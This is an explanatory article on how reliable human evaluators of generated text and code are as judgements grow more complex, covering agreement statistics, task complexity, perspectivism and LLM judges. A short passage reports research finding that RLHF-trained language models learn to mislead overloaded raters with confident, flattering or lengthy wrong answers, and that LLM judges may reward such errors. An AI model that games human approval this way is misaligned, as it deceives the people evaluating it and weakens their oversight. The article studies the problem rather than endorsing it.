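# How reliable human evaluators are as judgements of text and code grow more complex

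## What human evaluation measures and what makes a judgement complex

Human evaluation is the practice of having people, called raters, judge the quality or correctness of a system's output. In natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language, raters read summaries, translations, stories and chatbot replies. In software engineering, they read programs, bug fixes and short, tool-generated descriptions of code. Researchers use the ratings to decide which of two systems is better, to train new systems, and to check automatic measures of quality. These uses depend on the ratings being mostly right. Experiments in both fields suggest that raters do well on simple judgements and worse on complex ones. Testing that claim requires being clear about what a rating measures and what "complex" means.

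### How people rate text and code

The simplest form of rating is a yes/no question, such as whether a summary is faithful to the article or whether a program does what the specification says. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. On a rating scale, the rater gives a number, often from 1 to 5, for a named quality such as fluency. In error marking, the rater highlights each mistake in the output and usually labels its type.

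These forms lose different information. A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either output is good. A yes or no on a long document reduces everything the rater noticed to one answer, and doesn't show whether the rater read to the end. Error marking produces a record that a second person can check, but the rater has to find the errors first.

No single form of judgement dominates human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 284 papers on long-form text generation, excluding translation and code, from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Yes/no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales (graded answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree") in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used more than one form.

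The criteria raters judged varied even more. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers from two conferences held in 2018. Fluency was the most common criterion, with 13 uses, followed by naturalness with 8. Another 25 criteria appeared only once each. Two papers that both report "human evaluation" may therefore have measured quite different things.

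Almost all of these ratings are intrinsic, meaning that the rater judges the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation measures whether the output helps someone do their job, for example whether a nurse makes better decisions after reading a generated patient summary. Van der Lee and colleagues found extrinsic evaluations in only three of the 89 papers, compared with nearly a quarter in an earlier survey of work from 2005 to 2014. A rating therefore usually records a reader's opinion of a text without showing whether the text would serve its purpose.

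### Why ratings became the gold standard

A gold standard is a set of labels that researchers treat as correct and measure everything else against. The term fits best where a right answer exists. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, give the tagging of speech as an example, and point out that judgements of qualities like relevance or usefulness mostly have no right answer.

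Human evaluation became the gold standard for generated text largely because the alternatives were poor. The best-known automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many short word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference text, so a good summary in unexpected words scores low and a wrong one that resembles the reference scores high. Researchers exposed such failures mainly by correlating metric scores with human ratings, and Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) collect many of these comparisons in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. In one, crowd workers (people hired for small paid tasks online) rated summaries of 100 news articles, and ROUGE did not correlate significantly with their judgements of either content or language. Van der Lee and colleagues concluded that human evaluation "remains the gold standard" for assessing overall quality.

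The procedure doesn't test the ratings themselves, though. A low correlation shows that the metric and the raters differ, but not which of them is wrong. Gehrmann and colleagues describe human evaluations as highly variable and rarely replicable because they lack documentation. Yet developers have trained newer metrics to imitate human ratings, and researchers now also use the ratings to validate LLM judges, which are large language models that rate outputs in place of people.

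### Agreement is not accuracy

The usual way to check the quality of ratings is to measure agreement, which is how often several raters give the same answer for the same items. Accuracy is how often a rater's answer matches an independently established truth, such as the result of running a program against a thorough set of tests.

Amidei and colleagues distinguish stability, reproducibility and accuracy, following Klaus Krippendorff, a scholar of content analysis. Stability is whether a rater gives the same answer to the same item later. Reproducibility is whether different raters independently give the same answer. Accuracy is how closely the answers match a gold standard. Most studies measure reproducibility and use it as a proxy for accuracy. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) describes agreement as the "quasi-standard procedure for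 testing the accuracy of manual annotations". Teaching slides from UKP Lab (2014), a language technology group in Darmstadt, give a more cautious account. They present the idea that data are reliable if the raters agree as an assumption, and they call reliability one prerequisite for valid conclusions.

The rate at which two raters agree limits how high their average accuracy can be, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Suppose they each judge whether 100 programs work, answering yes or no for each one, and they agree on 85. On the 15 where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the other 85, they are either both right or both wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. Their average accuracy could therefore be as low as 7.5% or as high as 92.5%.

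Estimating accuracy from agreement requires extra assumptions. If two raters are equally accurate, better than chance, and make their mistakes independently, then 85% agreement implies that each is right about 92% of the time. Independence is the doubtful assumption, because a bug that is hard for one rater to see is hard for the other too, and two raters who both miss it still agree.

Low agreement can also mislead. If a strict rater always scores one point below a lenient colleague, the two never agree, yet they rank the outputs in the same order. For this reason, Amidei and colleagues want researchers to report correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, alongside agreement. That seems right when the aim is to rank systems. But correlation is no better than agreement as evidence of accuracy, since the scores of two raters who are both swayed by confident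 prose will correlate.

### Correcting for chance

Raters who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the raters would match if each kept their own share of yes and no answers but handed them out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. Take again the two raters who agree on 85 of 100 items:

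| | Each says yes half the time | Each says yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

The gap reflects a real difference in how much the raters agree on what to reject, rather than a quirk of the formula. In the left-hand column, each rater rejects about fifty outputs, and 42 or 43 of those are the same. In the right-hand column, each rejects about ten, and only two or three are the same, so the raters hardly agree on which outputs are bad.

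Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. The same two people could have a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced set of programs and a much lower one on a set where nearly every program works. Comparing kappas across studies with different mixes is therefore risky, and van der Lee and colleagues advise authors to report percentage agreement alongside kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. It works for any number of raters and for incomplete data. On a rating scale, it can also count 1 against 5 as a worse mismatch than 4 against 5, whereas ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. Researchers often ignore this difference. Amidei and colleagues found that nine of 24 papers reporting agreement on generated text used a coefficient that did not suit the data.

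Researchers disagree on how high a score should be. Krippendorff recommends discarding data that scores below 0.67 and drawing only tentative conclusions from scores up to 0.8. The statisticians Landis and Koch, whose scale is widely used, label anything above 0.4 "moderate" and anything above 0.6 "substantial". A kappa of 0.5 is therefore "moderate" on their scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's rule.

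### What makes a task complex

The standard definitions of task complexity come from research on people at work. In the 1986 theoretical paper *Task complexity*, Wood broke every task into its products, the acts it requires and the information cues a person has to attend to. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and cues. Coordinative complexity comes from the relations among them, as when one step has to wait for the result of another. Dynamic complexity arises when those relations change during the work. A rater who checks five separate facts in a news summary faces mostly component complexity. Checking whether a change to one function breaks another function three files away involves mostly coordinative complexity. Dynamic complexity matters less for ratings, because a finished text doesn't change while someone rates it.

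In 1988, Campbell identified four attributes that make a task complex: several possible ways to reach a result, several desired results, conflict among those results, and uncertainty about which way leads to which result. Rating text and code has all four. A program can be correct in many ways, so the rater can't just compare it with a model answer. A short text that summarizes a large body of data should be both complete and readable, but van der Lee and colleagues note that, past some point, improving one worsens the other. And a program that passes the tests available to the rater may still be wrong.

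Task complexity is how much a rater must read, know, hold in mind and combine to reach one judgement. It is a property of the task and the working conditions, whereas difficulty is what a particular person experiences. An expert who recognises a familiar pattern takes in several cues as one and finds the same task easier. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, insist on separating complexity from difficulty in the psychology of problem solving.

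If researchers call a task complex because people perform badly on it, then the statement that people perform badly on complex tasks is true by definition, and no experiment could contradict it. For a fair test, researchers have to decide what counts as complex before anyone looks at the scores.

Beckmann and Goode also argue that a task's complexity depends on how many cues a person has to process in parallel. When they compared how 294 students controlled four simulated systems, the total number of variables or relationships was a poor indicator of complexity. The largest number of influences on any one outcome looked more promising.

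This changes how one should think about length, the most visible form of complexity in evaluation. A list of fifty unrelated facts is tedious, but a rater can check it one line at a time. A ten-step proof is shorter and more complex, since an error in step three may only show in step nine. Length adds complexity to the extent that the rater has to carry earlier parts forward. (It may also tire the rater, which is a different problem.)

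A judgement also becomes more complex as the number of criteria grows. A rater who must give one overall score has to weigh accuracy, coverage, tone and brevity against each other without agreed weights. Scoring each criterion separately doesn't necessarily help. Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that scores on different criteria often correlate highly, which suggests that raters have trouble telling the criteria apart.

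Some measurements exist for the remaining forms. *Modeling the Complexity of Manual Annotation Tasks* (Fort, Nazarenko and Rosset, 2012) gives a method for scoring the complexity of annotation, the labelling of text by hand, on six dimensions from 0 to 1. Error marking is a kind of annotation, so most of the scheme applies to it.

Outside knowledge falls under what they call the weight of context. It is low when the rater needs only the neighbouring words or the guidelines, and reaches 1 when the rater needs the whole text and external sources as well. One of their examples is a project that marked places in biology abstracts where a gene had been renamed. The organisers had planned for annotators to read only the abstracts, but the annotators sometimes needed the full papers. A rater who checks a medical answer or a call to an unfamiliar software library may also need sources beyond the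 text.

Interacting parts raise the score on another dimension. Labelling a single item scores 0.25, marking a relation between two items scores 0.5, and marking relations among more than two scores 0.75. These values are conventions, so 0.5 does not mean twice as complex as 0.25. The ordering makes sense, though, because a rater must consider pairs of places to spot that a summary contradicts itself or that two parts of a program change the same variable, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the length of the text.

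Subtle errors are hard to judge because they are hard to find. Fort and colleagues measure this difficulty with what they call discrimination, which is 1 minus the share of candidate units that need a mark. For a 200-line program with one faulty line, taking lines as the units, discrimination is 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. The rater must also decide where the error begins and ends, which Fort and colleagues score separately. They cite an earlier experiment in which people corrected the output of an automatic tagger. When the tagger was very good and only a few scattered mistakes remained, even very good annotators could end up with worse results because their concentration lapsed. If this holds more generally, better systems are harder to evaluate. The formula doesn't account for how noticeable an error is. A misspelt word and an off-by-one error in a loop may be equally rare in a text, but the misspelling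 is easier to notice.

### Ambiguity and subjectivity

Raters also disagree for reasons that have little to do with complexity, such as ambiguity. An item is ambiguous when it or its instruction allows more than one reading. Fort and colleagues count ambiguity among their six dimensions, but their examples show that it can vary separately from the others. One task was to decide whether each pronoun in a text refers to something ("it fell") or is impersonal ("it rained"). Software had already marked the pronouns and there were only two labels, so the task scored 0 for discrimination (finding the items) and 0 for the choice of labels. It scored 1 for ambiguity because every pronoun could be either. Tagging gene names involved almost no ambiguity but scored 0.9 for discrimination and 1 for context. Fort and colleagues therefore recommend carefully written guidelines for the pronoun task and,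 for the gene task, automatic pre-marking with easy access to the context.

A judgement is subjective when two people can understand the item and the question perfectly and still give different, equally valid answers. A subjective question can be simple, such as "Is this function pleasant to read?", while a question with one right answer, such as "Does this sorting routine ever lose a record?", might take an hour to settle. If raters disagree about the sorting routine, at least one of them is wrong, but they may disagree about how pleasant the function is without anyone being mistaken, so accuracy has no clear meaning for that question.

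It is hard to tell from ratings alone why raters disagree. Amidei and colleagues discussed and revised their guidelines for judging automatically generated questions over several rounds, but some disagreement remained whatever they changed. They attributed it to the natural variability of human language, which is plausible for qualities like fluency. But disagreement could also persist because a judgement is too complex for the raters, and rewriting the guidelines would not fix that either. Separating the two causes requires an independently known answer to compare the ratings with.

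### When more options look like more complexity

Having more possible answers can also lower agreement, so the comparison has to control for the number of answers. Bayerl and Paul pooled 96 studies in which people labelled word senses, intonation or speech sounds, and found that schemes with more categories tended to have lower percentage agreement. They also cite a review of word-sense labelling that put the upper limit of agreement at 90% for coarse or two-way distinctions and at 67% to 80% for fine ones.

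Part of this effect is surely real, because more categories mean more boundaries to keep in mind. But extra options also make chance matches rarer. Two people guessing between two equally likely answers match half the time, and with ten answers only a tenth of the time. Bayerl and Paul had to leave kappa out of their analysis, mostly because too few studies reported it, so they could not separate the two effects.

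The survey by Mei and colleagues contains a small example with both numbers. To code their 284 papers, the two lead authors trained three colleagues and then tested them on five papers, comparing each one's answers with the leads' agreed answers. The last column below shows the chance agreement implied by the other figures, calculated by solving the kappa formula for it. It is approximate because the published figures are averages over the three coders.

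| Question type | Answers per coder | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 115 | 81% | 0.51 | about 61% |
| One choice from several | 30 | 69% | 0.52 | about 35% |
| Several choices allowed | 10 | 53% | 0.46 | about 13% |

Raw agreement drops by 28 points from the top row to the bottom, but kappa barely changes. Most of the apparent decline can come from the lower probability of agreeing by chance when there are more options. Comparing raw agreement on yes/no questions with raw agreement on longer lists of options is therefore not enough to show that complexity made the coders' judgements less reliable.

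The example supports no more than that, because five papers are a tiny sample and ten answers per coder in the bottom row are too few to estimate kappa precisely. The trainees were also compared with the lead authors' consensus, so the result measures how well they reproduced that standard rather than how well equals agree. A later passage in the same paper, offered as a model for reporting, gives different figures for what appears to be the same exercise, with a kappa of 0.54 on the yes/no questions and 0.25 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice ones. By those figures, agreement was lower on the richer questions even after correction for chance.

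## Four explanations of why raters do worse on complex tasks

Researchers who think that human ratings get worse on complex tasks give four main explanations. Some say that raters run out of attention, time or knowledge. Some blame badly designed tasks. Others argue that complex judgements often have no single right answer. And some think that people are unsuited to such judgements and that machines should make some or all of them. Few researchers hold only one of these positions.

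### Limits of the rater

Raters can judge fluency at a glance, but to judge whether a long text is accurate they have to read slowly, remember what came earlier and often draw on outside knowledge. A rater who is short of time or doesn't know the subject can still form an impression of the grammar and tone, and may use it in place of the judgement of accuracy the researchers wanted.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) argues that this substitution matters more as systems improve. Better systems make mostly content mistakes, such as stating a false fact or contradicting the source, and raters must read longer passages and more context. Fluency is still the easiest quality to assess, especially for non-experts who rate a few items each and have an incentive to work fast.

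Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, offer a psychological explanation based on processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in information. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to process. This is a case of the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of separate qualities. A rater trying to score factual completeness may partly be scoring how smoothly the text reads.

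If raters judge complex outputs by how good they look, their errors should lean towards accepting wrong outputs that look good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe overloaded raters who overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. They expect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make this worse, because it rewards a model for outputs that people would approve of, and a convincing wrong answer can earn the same reward as a right one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) also says that assertiveness distorts ratings, and concludes that ratings are "useful but imperfect proxies" for what developers want.

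The form of the rating can make the task harder. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people are not good at reducing a long response and a complex rubric to one number.

None of this implies that people can't make complex judgements. Wen and colleagues say that the correct answers used to check ratings typically come from experts working without a time limit, and their criticism is of ordinary raters under ordinary conditions. It remains unclear which limitation matters most. A larger budget can pay for more time and better-informed raters, but those raters might still be swayed by confident prose.

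### Faults of the task

Lucia Specia, of Imperial College London, gave a talk in 2021 with the title "Disagreement in Human Evaluation: Blame the Task not the Annotators". Her abstract, in the proceedings of the workshop *Human Evaluation of NLP Systems (HumEval)* (2021), sorts the causes of disagreement into two groups. Raters may lack training, incentives or expertise, and some cheat. Tasks may have vague definitions, poor guidelines or an unsuitable set-up, or they may be inherently subjective. A well-run experiment would control for many of these causes, Specia argues, but subjectivity is much harder to deal with. (She lists poor training under the rater, though it is the researcher who decides whether to train anyone.)

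In *Human eval*, a blog post about a 2024 workshop on reproducing human evaluations, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter explains how a faulty task can make good raters look bad. If a task is vague or complicated and the instructions lack detail, each rater will interpret it differently. In one of his examples, raters had to judge the fluency of a system's output, which defined the word "etchplain" as "see etchplain". That is useless as a definition, but it is unclear whether it is fluent. The raters had seen a few examples of fluency, none of them like this one, and they disagreed. In another study, raters had to count redundancies in descriptions, such as one of a pub that mentioned its "low price range" twice. It wasn't clear whether to count that as one redundancy, two or three. Careful, competent people could disagree on such items because they were in effect answering different questions.

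This account explains why raters would do worse on complex tasks even if they were capable of the judgement. Reiter observes that human evaluation is most useful for complex and fuzzy qualities, such as the safety of a health message, because automatic metrics handle those badly. But researchers will also find those qualities the hardest to explain. He recommends trial runs before hiring crowd workers or, better, having a group of domain experts agree on what they are measuring before they start. But in one of the reproductions he describes, a better definition of fluency helped little.

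Elangovan and colleagues count high task complexity as a design flaw, alongside vague guidelines and unsuitable raters, which makes complexity partly the researcher's choice. A question such as "How complete is this summary, from 1 to 5?" requires the rater to combine dozens of small judgements into one. The researcher could instead break a reference summary into single facts, ask the rater whether each one appears, and have a computer add up the answers. Elangovan and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for coherence, because coherence is a property of the whole text.

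Those who blame the task can also argue that researchers have seldom given raters a fair chance. Mei and colleagues found that only around half of the papers in their survey included guidelines for the raters or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Some researchers may have written guidelines without publishing them, so the figure is better evidence of poor reporting than of poor instructions. Clark and colleagues suspect that raters often go untrained because researchers assume anyone fluent in a language can evaluate machine-generated text in it.

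### No single right answer

Researchers usually collect several ratings of each item and combine them into one label by majority vote, mean or median. This assumes that each item has one true label and that each rating is a noisy measurement of it. Perspectivists reject that assumption and treat the variation among raters as information. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for this view and its difficulties.

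Fleisig and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. When raters judge a possibly offensive post about a minority, a rater from that minority may know more about its context than the others, and the average answer may be the prejudiced one. Because a majority vote discards that knowledge, Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to count lived experience as a form of expertise.

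Raters disagree about more than matters of taste. For example, they disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Fleisig and colleagues argue that such items may have no ground truth, whether the cause is ambiguity or a reasonable difference of opinion.

Complex judgements leave more room for such differences because they combine several criteria. If one rater cares most about whether an answer is free of discrimination and another about whether it is concise, they may prefer different answers without either having misread anything. Fleisig and colleagues add that both raters might be happy with a third answer that is concise and non-discriminatory, so their conflict comes partly from having to express two values as one preference.

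Perspectivism doesn't make every rating acceptable. A painting of a bird can be labelled a "painting" or a "bird" but not a "cat". Fleisig and colleagues would exclude raters without medical training from medical questions, but would include all members of a community when the question is about its norms. They accept that researchers still have to catch careless raters, which is harder when disagreement no longer counts against a rater. They suggest methods such as adding control items on which no reasonable person would disagree and checking whether a rater gives the same answer twice.

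They also adopt Röttger and colleagues' distinction between descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own opinions, and prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply strict guidelines. Disagreement in a prescriptive task probably means the guidelines have a gap, whereas in a descriptive task it is part of the result. In many real tasks, the designers mix the two without saying so, and then nobody can tell which kind of disagreement has occurred.

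He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, apply a similar argument to software engineering. They call treating a pool of possibly conflicting judgements as the single correct reference the "ground-truth illusion". For example, if three developers rate the adequacy of a code summary as 2, 3 and 5, the median is 3, so an LLM judge that answers 5 is two points off even though it agrees with one of the developers. They argue that there may not be a single true rating for subjective criteria such as adequacy or conciseness.

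The perspectivist argument is much weaker for judgements of correctness, because raters who disagree can't all be right. A perspectivist could reply only that real specifications are often unclear, which is true but is a problem with the specification.

### The wrong instrument

For some judgements, tools already do better than people. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, accept that such tests measure functional correctness accurately, but note that the set of tests must be comprehensive and needs a working environment to run in. Tests also can't measure whether code is readable or whether a summary of it is any good. A formal proof covers every permitted input, but it shows only that the program meets a written specification, so somebody still has to judge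 whether the specification describes what the users need.

He, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious proposal for LLM judges in *From Code to Courtroom*. They want an LLM judge to be "a true surrogate for human evaluation" and imagine reliable ones by 2030 and beyond. Such a judge would assess qualities like usefulness without a reference answer, and would ideally explain its verdict. They cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, specialised knowledge and money it takes. Human raters also tire, unlike models. He, Shi and colleagues expect models' judgements to be close to those of human experts because developers often train models on human feedback.

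But if Wen and colleagues are right that human approval rewards convincing errors, a judge trained on human approval may reward them too.

Other would-be replacers claim less. Wang and colleagues think that LLM judges could potentially take over from people in certain software tasks. Reiter (2024), in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, sorts evaluations by how replaceable the people are:

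- Machines could take over most rating and ranking by crowd workers or students, who are unlikely to resemble a system's real users anyway.
- They could take over some error marking by domain experts, but only after experts have done enough of it to know what to look for.
- They can't replace studies of real-world impact, which by definition require people to use the system.

Reiter's scheme gives the simpler judgements to machines and keeps people for the subtle ones, which is nearly the opposite of replacing raters where they are weakest. He takes a similar position in *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), where he says that rating scales seem to work less well for problems of meaning in high-quality text, and that more researchers now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems instead. He also says that LLM judges seem to work in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers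 use them without checking.

A more modest aim is to save human effort without giving up human judgement. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that automatic methods could shortlist candidates for people to evaluate. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) describes an approach by Ahmed and colleagues in which a model's confidence determines which items it may label, and concludes that LLM judges are most reliable when paired with human raters. However, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see the machine's label first may simply approve it. If they grade first, they avoid this influence but do the difficult work without help.

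Anyone who wants to replace human raters also has to show that the replacement is better. The usual check, correlation with human ratings, can't show this, because a judge that matched unreliable raters perfectly would be just as unreliable. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the check works only if the human ratings are themselves valid. Elangovan and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". It is greatest on complex tasks, where the case for replacing people rests on their being unreliable.

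### Where the explanations are compatible

Much of the apparent dispute is about emphasis. Elangovan and colleagues think that raters have cognitive biases and that good design should limit the damage, so they treat the rater's limits and the task's faults as parts of one problem. Specia treats subjectivity as part of the task, which puts her close to the perspectivists despite her paper's title. Reiter recommends recording the whole distribution of opinions when raters genuinely disagree. Fleisig and colleagues think disagreement may be a sign of confusing instructions, which they advise researchers to revise.

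Even the ground-truth illusion doesn't require anyone to keep human raters. Junda He is the lead author of both *From Code to Courtroom* and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, and the later paper still aims for LLM judges that can replace people. It calls for a fairer comparison between LLM judges and human raters.

The explanations imply different ways of handling conflicting ratings, such as the 2, 3 and 5 given to the code summary. If the task was too hard for the raters, the researcher should find an expert with more time. If the question was vague, the researcher should rewrite it and collect new ratings. If all three ratings are defensible, the researcher should report all three, because pooling them would lose information.

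### What each explanation predicts

Not all of the predictions below come directly from the people who hold each position, but they follow from the arguments.

| Question | Raters reach their limits | Tasks are faulty | No single right answer | People are the wrong instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does performance still fall with complexity after allowing for chance and subjectivity? | Yes, with a rising false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept) | Only a little, if the question is clear and well divided | Much of the apparent fall disappears | Yes, enough to justify another method |
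| Do experts restore it? | Largely, if they have enough time | Not if the criteria stay vague | They rule out bad answers but still differ on the rest | Replacers: not at a workable cost. Effort-savers: yes, so save them for hard items |
| Do better tasks restore it? | Only if they reduce what the rater must read and combine | Yes, for the most part | They may raise agreement by imposing one view | Not enough to make human rating practical at scale |
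| Is disagreement error? | Usually, and agreement can be error too | It often means that raters answered different questions | Often not | For correctness, a test or proof can settle it |
| Can machines do better? | Yes, if they don't share the raters' shortcuts | Not with the same vague criteria | They can't find a single answer where none exists | Replacers: yes, at least for some tasks. Effort-savers: as partners |

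A fall in agreement on overall quality scores is consistent with all four explanations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A more informative experiment would have raters answer a question with one settled answer, such as whether a program meets a clear specification, and vary only the complexity of the items. If accuracy drops as complexity rises, vague criteria and legitimate differences of opinion are poor explanations.

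Experts often get more time and better instructions than crowd workers, so their better results may not come from expertise. When new guidelines raise agreement, raters may have become more accurate, or they may only have learned to apply the researcher's preference. Researchers can tell which only by checking the ratings against independently known answers.

Where no such answer exists, researchers can still check whether raters stick to their ratings. A rater who gives a 2 today and a 4 next week is not expressing a stable perspective, and neither is one who changes a rating as soon as a colleague points out an overlooked bug. A rater who has seen the same evidence as everyone else and keeps the same rating, for reasons the others recognise, is much harder to dismiss as wrong.

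## Agreement among raters of generated text

Most of the evidence that people rate complex texts less reliably comes from measuring agreement between raters. Few researchers have varied complexity on purpose. More often, complexity changed because they varied the kind of text, the amount of context or the form of the judgement. Agreement usually fell as complexity increased, but not always, and sometimes the raters who agreed more were no more accurate.

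### Rating stories

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska and colleagues (2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as raters of short stories. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a user, and had the language model GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

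No story was longer than 150 words, so the stories hardly varied in length, but they did vary in how well their sentences fitted together. The teachers didn't know that a machine had written some of the stories, and they spent time trying to work out what the author of a strange passage might have meant. They rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. Their average time per story rose from 69.8 to 87.3 seconds, although practice should have made them faster. All three said that coherence was easy to rate in the human stories and the hardest quality to rate in the GPT-2 ones.

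Karpinska and colleagues say in their summary that agreement also dropped on the machine text, but this is only partly right. The table below shows the percentage of stories that got the same score from all three teachers, followed by Krippendorff's alpha. It includes a repeat of the study with three other certified teachers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork.

| Quality | First teachers, human stories | First teachers, GPT-2 stories | Upwork teachers, human stories | Upwork teachers, GPT-2 stories |
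|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 35.5%, 0.19 | 24.5%, 0.00 | 26%, 0.29 | 19%, 0.12 |
| Coherence | 25%, 0.14 | 13%, 0.17 | 30.5%, 0.11 | 12.5%, 0.06 |
| Relevance | 16%, 0.25 | 25.5%, 0.54 | 26%, 0.49 | 5%, 0.25 |
| Likability | 5%, −0.01 | 3%, −0.07 | 14.5%, 0.01 | 10.5%, 0.05 |

Among the first teachers, exact agreement fell for grammar and coherence but rose for relevance, where alpha more than doubled. The teachers found relevance the easiest quality to judge in the GPT-2 stories, many of which strayed from the prompt almost immediately, an obvious fault that is easy to agree on.

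For coherence, the teachers' exact agreement was roughly half as high on the GPT-2 stories as on the human ones, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was poor for both and barely changed. The teachers had given most of the human stories high marks, so their ratings often matched by chance, whereas their marks for the GPT-2 stories were more spread out.

The Upwork teachers fit the paper's summary better, since their agreement fell on grammar, coherence and relevance by both measures. Their alpha for relevance fell from 0.49 to 0.25, whereas the first group's rose. The appendix gives two different average relevance scores for the human stories, so these figures need some caution. With only three raters in a group, agreement seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are.

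The teachers could tell the two sources apart even though they agreed little on single stories. The first group agreed no better than chance about which human stories were more enjoyable than others, or which GPT-2 stories were, but their average likability score was 3.69 for the human stories and 2.96 for the GPT-2 ones. Ratings can therefore show which of two systems is better even when they are nearly useless for judging one output.

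The crowd workers' averages were less dependable. Karpinska and colleagues collected ratings of the same human stories on three days, using new workers with the same qualifications each time. Alpha for relevance was 0.27, 0.02 and 0.26, and the average relevance score was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Workers who saw only GPT-2 stories gave them 3.44, so a researcher using the third day's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt about as well as people did. Workers who saw both versions side by side rated the human stories higher, at 3.49 against 2.70 for GPT-2, although their alphas for relevance were only 0.20 and 0.06.

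Many of the workers can't have read the stories properly. Removing everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds would have discarded 42% of the ratings on average. The platform recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the real average was 22. The workers' average time fell from 135.3 to 91.5 seconds on the GPT-2 stories, while the teachers slowed down. Inattention on this scale would lower agreement on simple tasks too, so the teachers' ratings are much better evidence of how complexity affects agreement.

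To find out why the teachers disagreed, Karpinska and colleagues asked two of the first three teachers to reconsider the 60 stories on which they had differed most over grammar, coherence or relevance. The two first rated each story again without seeing their old scores. Karpinska and colleagues attributed about 20% of the disputes to honest mistakes, which the body of the paper describes as cases where a teacher disagreed with their own earlier rating, and the appendix as cases where the two teachers now agreed with each other. The teachers then discussed the stories they still disputed and reached a consensus on 80% of them.

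Some disagreements arose because one teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on. Others arose because the teachers had understood the prompt differently, or because they disagreed about whether slang that suited the prompt was bad grammar. The disagreements that persisted came from one teacher being stricter than the other.

The raters' limits and the vagueness of the task both contributed to the disagreements, few of which look like settled differences of perspective. But the session covered only the worst disagreements between two teachers, and their consensus doesn't prove that the final rating was right, because one may have given way.

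### Telling human text from machine text

Unlike the story ratings, the judgments that Clark and colleagues collected could be checked against a right answer. They asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes of at least 100 words, and the machine-written ones came from either GPT-2 or its larger successor, GPT-3. Raters answered on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

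The raters correctly judged whether a person or a machine wrote the text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Agreement among the raters, measured by alpha, was at most 0.10 for GPT-2 and 0.05 for GPT-3. But the raters were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, and in both conditions around half of their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

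The question, instructions and minimum length were the same for both models, so the main difference was how subtle the clues were. Most raters seem to have kept looking for obvious ones. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 responses from the GPT-3 groups and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Most of the rest were beliefs about what machines can write. Raters also drew opposite conclusions from the same features. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others took them as a sign of a machine. Overall, raters judged about two thirds of the texts to be human-written, when only half were.

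Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on another 1,170 workers, all with GPT-3 text. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with the answers explained, and 53% after practice with pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts with explained answers made a significant difference overall, and the difference wasn't significant within any one kind of text.

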